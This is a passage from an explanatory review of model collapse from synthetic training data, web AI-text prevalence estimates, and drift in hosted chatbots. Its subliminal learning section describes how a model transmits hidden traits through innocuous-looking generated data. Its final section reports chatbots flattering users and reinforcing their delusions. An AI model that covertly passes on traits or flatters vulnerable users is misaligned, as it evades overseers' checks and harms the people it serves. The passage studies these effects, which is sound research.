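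These results are about what happens after unlimited rounds, and the damage may take a very long time to appear. If 1% of a model's data comes from an unanchored model, then under the regression formula it takes on only one ten-thousandth of the unanchored model's squared error. If the unanchored model's error grows by E₁ each round, it will take 10,000 rounds to add E₁ to the other model's error.

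The proof also assumes that every source supplies at least a fixed share of the data in each round. This excludes endless accumulation, in which the real data's share shrinks towards zero. With accumulation, the model's error would stay below 1.64 times E₁, but the ratio would still grow without limit because the comparison model would get another batch of real data every round. Most developers probably train on some human text, so few models are likely to be completely unanchored. But a developer using another model's output may find it hard to tell whether that model has learned from an unanchored one.

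## Experiments that train language models on generated text

Researchers train chains of language models, each partly or wholly on text that earlier models generated, to test whether real language models behave like the simple models in the mathematics. Most of the models are small and the chains short, because researchers have to train every model in the chain.

### A chain of models fine-tuned on Wikipedia

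The group that introduced the term model collapse began with a ready-made model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then repeated three steps nine times:

1. Take the original articles in blocks of 64 tokens.
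2. Have the newest model continue each block for another 64 tokens.
3. Fine-tune the next model on these continuations, which together are as long as the original articles.

They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

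When the researchers kept none of the original text for training, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, or about 0.5 to 0.6 in loss. (Their wording could also mean a rise from 20 to 28, but that wouldn't fit the starting value of 34.) The later models were clearly worse than the first but still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because these models also made ten passes over their data instead of five.

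The text itself got visibly worse. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model wrote a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The way the researchers generated text probably added to the damage. They used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random, and so rarely produces unusual wording. The output contained many repeated phrases. To test whether repetition was causing the collapse, they penalised it, and perplexity doubled. But a penalty also makes a model less likely to use words that it should repeat, so the test doesn't rule out repetition as part of the cause.

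### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained new language models from scratch in every round. The models had 9 to 125 million parameters, and the original data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original set contained. The researchers defined collapse as error that gets notably worse from round to round.

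The results for the smallest model, which has the GPT-2 architecture, give the loss on held-out stories from the original set.

| Training data | Loss when sampling at temperature 1.0 | Loss when sampling at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories only (first model) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Accumulate, fourth model | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Synthetic only, growing batch, fourth model | 2.18 | not tested |
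| Replace, fourth model | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Replace, tenth model | 2.91 | 9.85 |

A loss of 9.85 is a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 6 for the first model, so replacing the data and sampling at a low temperature ruined the model. Accumulating data prevented this at both temperatures. Comparison with the growing synthetic batch, which is as large as the accumulated data, suggests that extra data accounted for about a third of accumulation's advantage over replacement at temperature 1.0, and keeping the old stories for the rest.

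The fall from 1.82 to 1.74 may have come from longer training rather than from any benefit of the generated stories, because the first model saw each original story only once, while the fourth trained on four times as much text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the "real" data in a simple style, so the experiment shows what happens when small models copy simple text from larger ones. Such text contains fewer rare items to lose than human writing does.

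Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, Nvidia's set of instructions and responses, and continued for ten rounds. For all three sizes, test loss rose under replace training and stayed stable under accumulate training. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the word "collapse" for models that deteriorate until they are useless.

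They also tested fixed-budget training, by fine-tuning language models and by pre-training them on TinyStories. Loss rose more than under accumulation but less than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. By the tenth model, only about a tenth of the training sample is original on average, the same share that limited the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' second version.

Another of Kazdan's experiments tested whether the number of original examples matters more than their share of the training set. The researchers generated 55,000 usable responses with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, mixed them with the original data in different proportions, and trained a new model on each mixture. Taken separately, the number of original examples explained about 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share explained about 34%. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding about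 1,024 synthetic ones helped. With more original examples, adding synthetic ones almost always did harm, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the original data. There was only one round of training, so the harm came from the quality of the generated text and could not have built up over successive rounds.

### Diversity that the average does not measure

A model's loss on human text doesn't measure how varied its own writing is, because variety also depends on how the software picks tokens. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, for example, leaves the loss unchanged but makes the output much more uniform.

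Gerstgrasser's results under accumulation show that the loss is a weak measure of variety in generated text. The fourth model trained on four batches of stories, three of them synthetic. Sampling those three at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0 raised its loss by only 0.01. The original stories were enough to keep the loss low, but a low loss doesn't show that the model's own stories stayed varied.

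Gerstgrasser and colleagues did see variety fall under accumulation when they trained a chain of models to generate pictures of faces. The faces eventually became almost identical under replacement. Under accumulation, error rose slowly and the faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

Shumailov and colleagues used their first model to calculate the perplexity of each passage that later models generated. Over the generations, more passages had a low perplexity, meaning that they were very typical of the first model's writing. But a growing number had a perplexity so high that the first model would hardly ever have written them. The average perplexity can hide both changes. If 90 passages out of 100 go from a perplexity of 30 to 20 and the other ten go from 30 to 120, the average is still 30.

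*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar narrowing with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which is 64 times the size of OPT-125m. The researchers used it to generate text based on WikiText-2. At temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0, the generated text had low perplexity much more often than the human text did. When they trained a chain of five models on text generated at a temperature of 1.0, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose with every model.

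Perplexity is only an indirect measure of variety. Xie and Hu recommend also watching the vocabulary for early signs of collapse, such as a fall in the number of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. This catches repeated phrases but misses a model that keeps making the same point in different words. For that, researchers need a measure of meaning. Luo and colleagues use one that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and then calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If all the answers are equally probable,

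effective number of meanings = 1 / (average squared similarity)

The measure is 1 when ten answers all mean the same thing and 2 when they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings. Luo and colleagues give more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, and use the logarithm of the measure to choose training questions. Researchers could also use the measure to track how a chain's answers to a fixed set of questions narrow over time.

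Average test scores can hide losses too. Luo and colleagues sorted grade-school mathematics problems by the skills they require and estimated which skills Llama 3 had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The model got better at problems involving money and data, which were already strengths, and worse at algebra and scheduling, which were not. The researchers call this a polarisation of competence. Their estimates are rough because a language model assigned the skills to the problems and no expert checked the assignments.

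### Attempts to prevent collapse

One remedy for collapse is to find generated text and remove it or use less of it. Drayson and colleagues (2025), whose work Luo and colleagues summarise, showed that software for detecting machine-written text can reduce collapse. Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse by using a verifier to select good synthetic examples. Amin and colleagues (2025) found that even weak data can support continued improvement if developers curate it properly. A detector would discard a correct machine-written proof, while a verifier would keep it and might discard a human's mistake.

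Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose training a small neural network to select generated data so that each round's estimates move back towards those from trusted data. They aim to prevent collapse without enlarging the data set every round. They tested the method on simple statistical distributions such as the bell curve, so it is still unclear whether it would work for language, where good data can't be described by a few parameters.

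Luo and colleagues set a harder goal than avoiding damage, which is that each round should produce a better model than the last. They define collapse as a fall in performance on held-out tests. Their method, KITE, has four steps in each round:

1. Estimate the model's weak skills from the training questions it gets wrong.
2. Have the model write 2,000 new questions on those skills. To encourage unusual questions, multiply each token's probability by its rank to the power of 0.75 and rescale, so that the tenth most probable token gets 5.6 times the boost of the first.
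3. Generate ten answers to each question and measure how many different meanings they have. Discard the questions with the most and least disagreement, and keep 500 of the rest.
4. Have a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, check the answers. Then fine-tune the original model on the human data and all the synthetic data so far.

The researchers tested KITE on five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. One control was trained only on the human data. Another added questions from Self-Instruct, an older method in which the model writes new questions based on a few examples. GPT-5 mini checked the answers for both KITE and Self-Instruct. The figures are average accuracy after five rounds.

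| Model | Before fine-tuning | Human data only | Human data and Self-Instruct | Human data and KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

Adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data made every model slightly worse than human data alone, even though a stronger model had checked the answers, so checking answers is not enough if the questions are poor. KITE did better than human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. On Llama 3 8B, leaving out the search for weak skills lowered the average from 45.2% to 43.2%, while leaving out the boost for unlikely tokens lowered it only to 44.9%. Llama 3.2 3B kept improving over nine rounds, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

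KITE's models also trained on more examples than the human-only models, and the researchers didn't test adding an equal number of new human questions, so it is unclear whether KITE's questions are as good as human ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 mini makes the method partly distillation, so it doesn't show that a model can keep improving entirely by itself.

Some of the published scores also look odd. For two of the five models, a rival method called ToEdit, which edits individual tokens in generated text, has exactly the same scores as the human-only control on all four benchmarks. The mathematics scores are supposedly averages of three runs on 500 questions, yet they all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, when such averages would usually include fractions. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on differences of less than a point.

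### How the experiments differ from commercial training

Replacing the training data each round makes collapse much more likely than it is in practice, where data tends to accumulate. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably accumulating both human and machine-written text. Most of the chains of models also received no new human text after the first round. Kazdan and colleagues say their own experiments are pessimistic because they ignored the quality of the generated text, whereas engineers normally filter such text heavily. Beam search and low temperatures also make the experiments harsher, although developers who want accurate data may choose low temperatures too.

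Other design choices also limit the damage these experiments can show. Ten rounds may be too few for slow losses to appear, particularly under accumulation, and the TinyStories results above for accumulation stop at the fourth model. In Shumailov's chain, human text prompted every generated passage, which kept reintroducing topics that the model might otherwise have dropped. Luo and colleagues restarted from the same original model every round, so errors could carry over only through the data. The researchers also knew which text was original, unlike developers who collect web pages.

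The effect of model size is harder to judge. Small models copy text less accurately, which should speed up collapse, but researchers usually test them on simple material, which has less variety to lose. In models from 9 million to 27 billion parameters, replacing the original data with generated text did harm, and keeping the original data while adding generated text prevented most of it. But the largest models were only fine-tuned on a small data set, which is much weaker evidence about pre-training a large model from scratch.

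Training one model on its own output could also make collapse either more or less likely than it is on the real web. The model's mistakes return in its training data, whereas several independently trained models might make different mistakes that partly cancel out. But companies train on much of the same text and on one another's output, so their models may make the same mistakes. Repeated self-training also doesn't always strengthen a model's habits. Roe and colleagues (2026), whose work Luo and colleagues also summarise, found that behavioural traits mostly stabilised when they repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own output.

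Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, but that applies only if the original data is gone. A developer who has kept the human text can train a new model on it.

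## Synthetic data in large training runs and on the web

Outsiders would find it hard to recognise collapse in a commercial model, because developers usually change the data, size and training method all at once with each new model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech wrote that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread, but that evidence from realistic pre-training was limited. Their experiments are the largest controlled test of generated text in pre-training described here.

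### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The human-written text came from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rephrased some of these pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the pages. The researchers then measured loss on varied English text that excluded code and mathematics.

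| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Two-thirds rephrased, one-third web | Similar to one-third |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbook, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
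| Two-thirds textbook, one-third web | Worse |

A finer search put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, though the shares listed for that search include none between 20% and 50%. The best share of textbook text was often below 5% for small models and small amounts of data. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better training data than those from a 3-billion-parameter version, but a 70-billion-parameter version gave no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-like prose was consistently worse.

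So a large share of generated text need not damage a model in one round of pre-training. The benefit may be smaller in commercial training, though, because developers filter their web text. Filtering removes some of the messy text that rephrasing would improve, so rephrasing would probably help less.

The poor results for synthetic textbooks are also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues say the results fit the pattern that theories of collapse predict. But human-written textbooks might also prepare a model badly for the rest of the web, and none of the runs tested that. The test text also left out code and mathematics, for which textbooks might be most useful.

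The researchers also fitted scaling laws to estimate the floor for each mixture's loss. Every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated floor than web text alone, whereas the strong collapse result predicts that any fixed share of synthetic data raises the floor. This may be because the theory assumes the real training data follows the same rule as the test data, and unfiltered web pages differ from the test text. However, the web pages had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text, which doesn't support this explanation. The estimated floors are also uncertain. Text consisting only of textbook chapters had a lower estimated floor than web text, despite doing notably worse in the actual runs.

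The researchers trained each model on text from one fixed generator, so these experiments could not show damage building up over several generations. When the researchers extrapolated to larger models trained on 50 billion tokens, purely rephrased text fell behind web text, and the advantage of adding one-third textbook text shrank.

### What developers disclose

According to Kang and colleagues, Meta described in 2025 a separate "mid-training" stage, between pre-training and reinforcement learning, that used synthetic reasoning data. Microsoft's Phi models used textbook-style text in pre-training. The Phi-4 Technical Report (2024) argued that such text particularly improves reasoning when a developer has so much compute that more web text adds little. It also acknowledged that the text can be poorly grounded in facts and make a model more likely to invent things.

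Kang and colleagues observe that developers rely less on synthetic pre-training data for their largest models. To judge the risk of collapse, an outsider would need to know how much of the training text is synthetic, which models generated it, and whether the developer still trains on its older human-written text.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that language models had written or edited the text on about 24% of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots going back to 2019, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year, up from about 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

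| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| On the most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |

The researchers used two detectors. Open Pangram is a small language model that its developer fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars uses a pair of language models, without such fine-tuning, to test whether a text is suspiciously predictable. Both detectors flag some human writing and miss some machine writing, so the share of pages they flag is not the same as the share that models wrote.

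If A is the true share of AI-written pages, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = s · A + f · (1 − A)

and therefore

A = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of machine-written texts in a large English benchmark. To find f, they ran it on English web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text, and it flagged 4.5% of them. Suppose it now flags 200 out of 1,000 English pages. The formula gives

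A = (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045) ≈ 0.23

About 230 of the pages are machine-written. The detector catches about 165 of them and misses 65, and it also flags about 35 of the 770 human-written pages. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share of machine-written pages is below about 14% and too low when it is above. The researchers' full model makes this correction for many groups of pages at once and includes the uncertainty about the error rates in its result.

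Some of the error rates are much less certain than others. For languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written texts in the benchmark, so if it flags 6% of pages and makes almost no false alarms, the corrected share is about 17%. But the benchmark covers only some languages and uses text from models of about 2023, so the detector may catch a different proportion of the machine-written pages now on the web. If it catches 50%, the corrected share is 12%. The second detector doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the researchers ran it only on pages with English text and, according to their fitted model, it distinguished human from machine-written web pages hardly better than chance.

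They had good evidence that the flags on old pages were mistakes. A newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The correction also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays about the same, apart from one limited shift that the model allows after 2021. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, the rate may have kept rising.

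Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower estimate using the same archive and detector. It ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages and found signs of AI writing or substantial editing on one in ten of the 10,000 pages from July 2026. Pew did not correct this figure for errors, but errors alone may not explain the gap. Pew flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, compared with about 5% in Visokay and colleagues' sample from before 2022, so it probably set a stricter threshold. Subtracting that 1% from the latest figure leaves 9%. Visokay and colleagues' results imply a true share of about 28% for all pages containing English. For that to be right, Pew's setting would have to catch only a third of AI-written pages. This is possible, but confirming it would require testing both settings on the same labelled pages.

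Figures for new pages are higher than those for the whole archive because the archive still contains many old pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on websites saved by the Internet Archive. They found AI text on about 35% of newly published English-language sites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew found it on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026).

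None of these figures measures the share of generated text in a training set. Developers discard many pages and can keep older snapshots, and both practices probably lower that share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that long pages contain AI text about twice as often as short ones, so the share of tokens could be higher than the share of pages. All the estimates also group articles that a person wrote and a chatbot edited with articles that a chatbot wrote from scratch, although an edited article may preserve everything the person knew.

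That difference matters most for the least linked sites, which account for most of the growth. These sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and may be the only source of some facts. Little is lost if a dog breeder uses a chatbot to tidy up notes on a rare breed, but if the chatbot writes generic advice instead, the web has one less source on that breed. A detector can't distinguish between these two cases.

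### What rising benchmark scores can hide

Frontier models' benchmark scores kept rising through September 2026, while generated text was spreading across the web. This is good evidence against general collapse, because a model that had become much worse at predicting human writing would usually do worse on most tests. Any general damage must have been smaller than the gains from more compute, better data selection and post-training. There could still be some damage, and finding out would require training the same model again without the generated text.

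Generated training data could also raise scores misleadingly if it contained benchmark questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a check of rephrased web text for any run of ten words or tokens that also appeared in a test. At most 0.057% of the generated documents contained such a run. But the model that generated them was used to reword text, and this check would miss a reworded question.

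An average score shows little about rare knowledge. If 10 of a test's 1,000 questions concern obscure facts and a new model can no longer answer any of them, its score falls by one percentage point. A gain of five points on the other questions would hide the loss. To detect it, a developer would have to keep a separate set of questions about rare facts and report those results separately.

Worse performance in smaller languages can be hidden in the same way, and an English test can't measure it. Kang and colleagues found high loss on some tokens that were common in their test text but rare or missing in a training set, such as ones used in Danish and Turkish. The synthetic text also used a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages. They did not test whether this harmed models' use of other languages, but English-only rephrasing would give a model less training in them.

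Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong also do not measure variety of style. A model that explains every solution in the same words gets the same score as one that explains each differently, even if users find the first much less useful for writing.

### Direct measurements of sameness

Comparisons of human and machine writing show narrowing in some respects but not others. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) measured how similar in meaning pairs of news articles on the same topic were. Articles generated by GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models were less similar to one another on average than human articles, and so more diverse by that measure. But their similarity varied less from pair to pair, with a standard deviation 0.019 to 0.030 lower, depending on the model. For example, human reporters might produce some near-copies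 and some articles with a completely different angle, while a model's articles all differ by a moderate amount.

All three models showed this reduced variation, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. The study compares models with people rather than with earlier models, so it is not evidence of collapse. Post-training or the token sampling method could narrow a model's output even if people had written all its pre-training text. A direct test would give the same prompts to several generations of a model, with the same sampling settings, and measure how the range of answers changes.

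There is some evidence that the web is becoming more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text, and The Decoder reports that they found support for two: websites covered a narrower range of meanings, and their tone became more positive. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), reports no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy or stylistic diversity. A fall could still have occurred but been too small or too noisy for the study to detect. The study also can't separate the effect of AI text from other changes to the web between 2022 and 2025.

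### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can transmit a model's habits even if it does no general harm. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Xie and Hu and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

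1. Give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, either by fine-tuning it or by writing the trait into its system prompt.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it about owls.
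5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often gave the teacher's favourite. Everything but numbers had been removed from the data, so stray mentions of owls could not explain this. The trait did not transfer when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student with different base models. If the numbers had contained information about the trait that any model could pick up, changing the base model should have made little difference. Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning.

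Later work suggests why it matters that teacher and student share a base model. In a model, raising the probability of one token can also raise the probability of unrelated ones. A preference for owls slightly changes which digits the teacher outputs, and training the student to output the same digits may move its weights in a direction that also makes "owl" more likely. A different base model would have different accidental links between tokens. In support of this explanation, Schrodi and colleagues (as summarised by Nief and colleagues) found that the effect disappeared when they excluded from training the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions.

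Xie and Hu distinguish subliminal learning from collapse because it takes only one round of training and can transmit good traits as well as bad ones without making the student less capable. Measures against collapse may therefore not prevent subliminal learning. For example, a verifier that accepts only correct answers would not necessarily remove the pattern that carries the trait. The condition that teacher and student share a base also matters in practice, since a developer might well use one version of a model to generate training data for another version built on the same base.

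Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They fine-tuned small open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million, and a higher rank trains more. The effect was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It occurred in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. A love of dolphins did not transfer in any of the models.

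The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt.

These results make subliminal learning seem a smaller risk for pre-training, which adjusts all the weights, than for fine-tuning with LoRA. But the researchers tested only small models and a few harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

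## Repeated tests of the same hosted model

The simplest way to look for behaviour drift is to ask a hosted model the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. The best-known study of this kind is from 2023, and the dispute over it shows how such comparisons can go wrong.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's dated March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They set the temperature to 0.1 and used the default system prompt. The results show what a customer would notice if OpenAI moved an alias from the March snapshot to the June one, but they don't show that a fixed snapshot changes.

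| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code that runs as submitted and passes tests | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Answer questions by searching Wikipedia | 7,405 | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Pass a US medical licensing exam | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Solve visual puzzles | 467 | 24.6% | 27.2% |
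| Answer sensitive questions directly | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| Give an opinion in a survey | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On primes, for example, it improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, about four times the larger figure, so chance can't account for most of the difference.

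Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by less than five points, but 12.2% of its answers were different in June, so the newer version must have corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Without a second run of the same version on that exam, it is unclear how many of those changes were random.

Chen and colleagues cite a project that found smaller changes. ChatLog recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, and most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

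### A test made only of primes

The first version of the study used 500 numbers that were all prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that can't recognise a prime would get 100% on this test if it always answered "yes" and 0% if it always answered "no".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, the models were equally bad at the task, and only their default guess had changed.

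Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and on this expanded set accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March version identified about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites correctly, so it now seemed able to tell them apart. The June version identified about 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites correctly, so it was still answering "composite" almost regardless of the number.

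The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a prime factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a prime factor below 30, and about two-thirds are even or end in 5. Someone who labelled those two-thirds composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used that rule, but its score is no evidence that it could do more than check the last digit.

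The revised study provides better evidence that GPT-4 had stopped following an instruction in the prompt to think step by step. With the instruction, its answers averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, the length of "[No]". Without it, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Adding the instruction raised the March score by 24.4 points and left the June score almost unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June version skip the steps, though they point out that even the March version usually listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them.

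The happy-number task is more convincing. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range, so a habit of answering yes or no can't produce a high score. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, then doing the same to each result, eventually gives 1, as it does for 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1).

| Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Without "think step by step" | 27.0% | 32.0% |
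| With "think step by step" | 83.6% | 35.2% |

About a third of the ranges contained exactly one happy number, so always answering "1" would have scored nearly as well as the June version. The two versions did about equally badly when the prompt did not ask for working. The large gap appeared only when the prompt asked for it, because the March version wrote out its steps and the June version did not.

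### Lost capability and changed behaviour

A model's capabilities are what it can do when given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, and that regular fine-tuning then changes its behaviour. They therefore expect behaviour to change often after release and capabilities to stay largely the same. This holds only if the provider keeps the same pre-trained model. A provider that routes requests to a smaller model, or stores the weights less precisely, could reduce the system's capabilities.

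In the coding test, a change in behaviour looked like a lost capability. The prompt asked for code without any other text. The June version put three quotation marks before and after its code, which chat programs use to display code neatly, so the automatic judge rejected the whole submission. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose from 10% to 70%. With only 50 problems, some of the apparent improvement over March could be chance, but the scores show no sign of a decline in coding ability.

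Formatting also affected apparent improvements. In the Wikipedia task, a program passed GPT-4's replies to a search tool and needed them in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the March version found the right answer but the program couldn't read it. Some of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may reflect better formatting. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter.

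Trying other prompts can help distinguish a lost capability from a changed behaviour. If a new wording restores the old performance, the capability is still there, but if several wordings fail, it may be gone or nobody may have found the right prompt yet. For the happy numbers, a useful experiment would be to find a wording that makes the June version write out its steps and see whether its score returns to about 84%. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability.

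Whether a model's behaviour has changed or it has lost a capability, the customer's product is broken until someone finds the cause. The distinction matters to the customer mainly because the remedies differ. A new prompt, or a line of code that strips the quotation marks, can fix a changed behaviour, but a lost capability requires a different model.

### GPT-5 under one name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, such as one from a user who believes that everyday noises contain personal signs. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. The researchers ran every opening with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, which made 56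 conversations.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. Each instance scored one to three points, depending on its strength. The figures are the human graders' average points per reply.

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
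|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI offers these two API models so that developers can test what ChatGPT users get. But GPT-4o showed far more harmful behaviour through the API than on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, but with 14 conversations each, the difference in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error.

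The researchers ran these tests in early October 2025 and compared the API results with those of Spiral-Bench, an automated benchmark that had used the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the model offered under the same name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar ratio. This comparison relies on GPT-5's grading alone. The human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but by a ratio of only 2.6 to 1.

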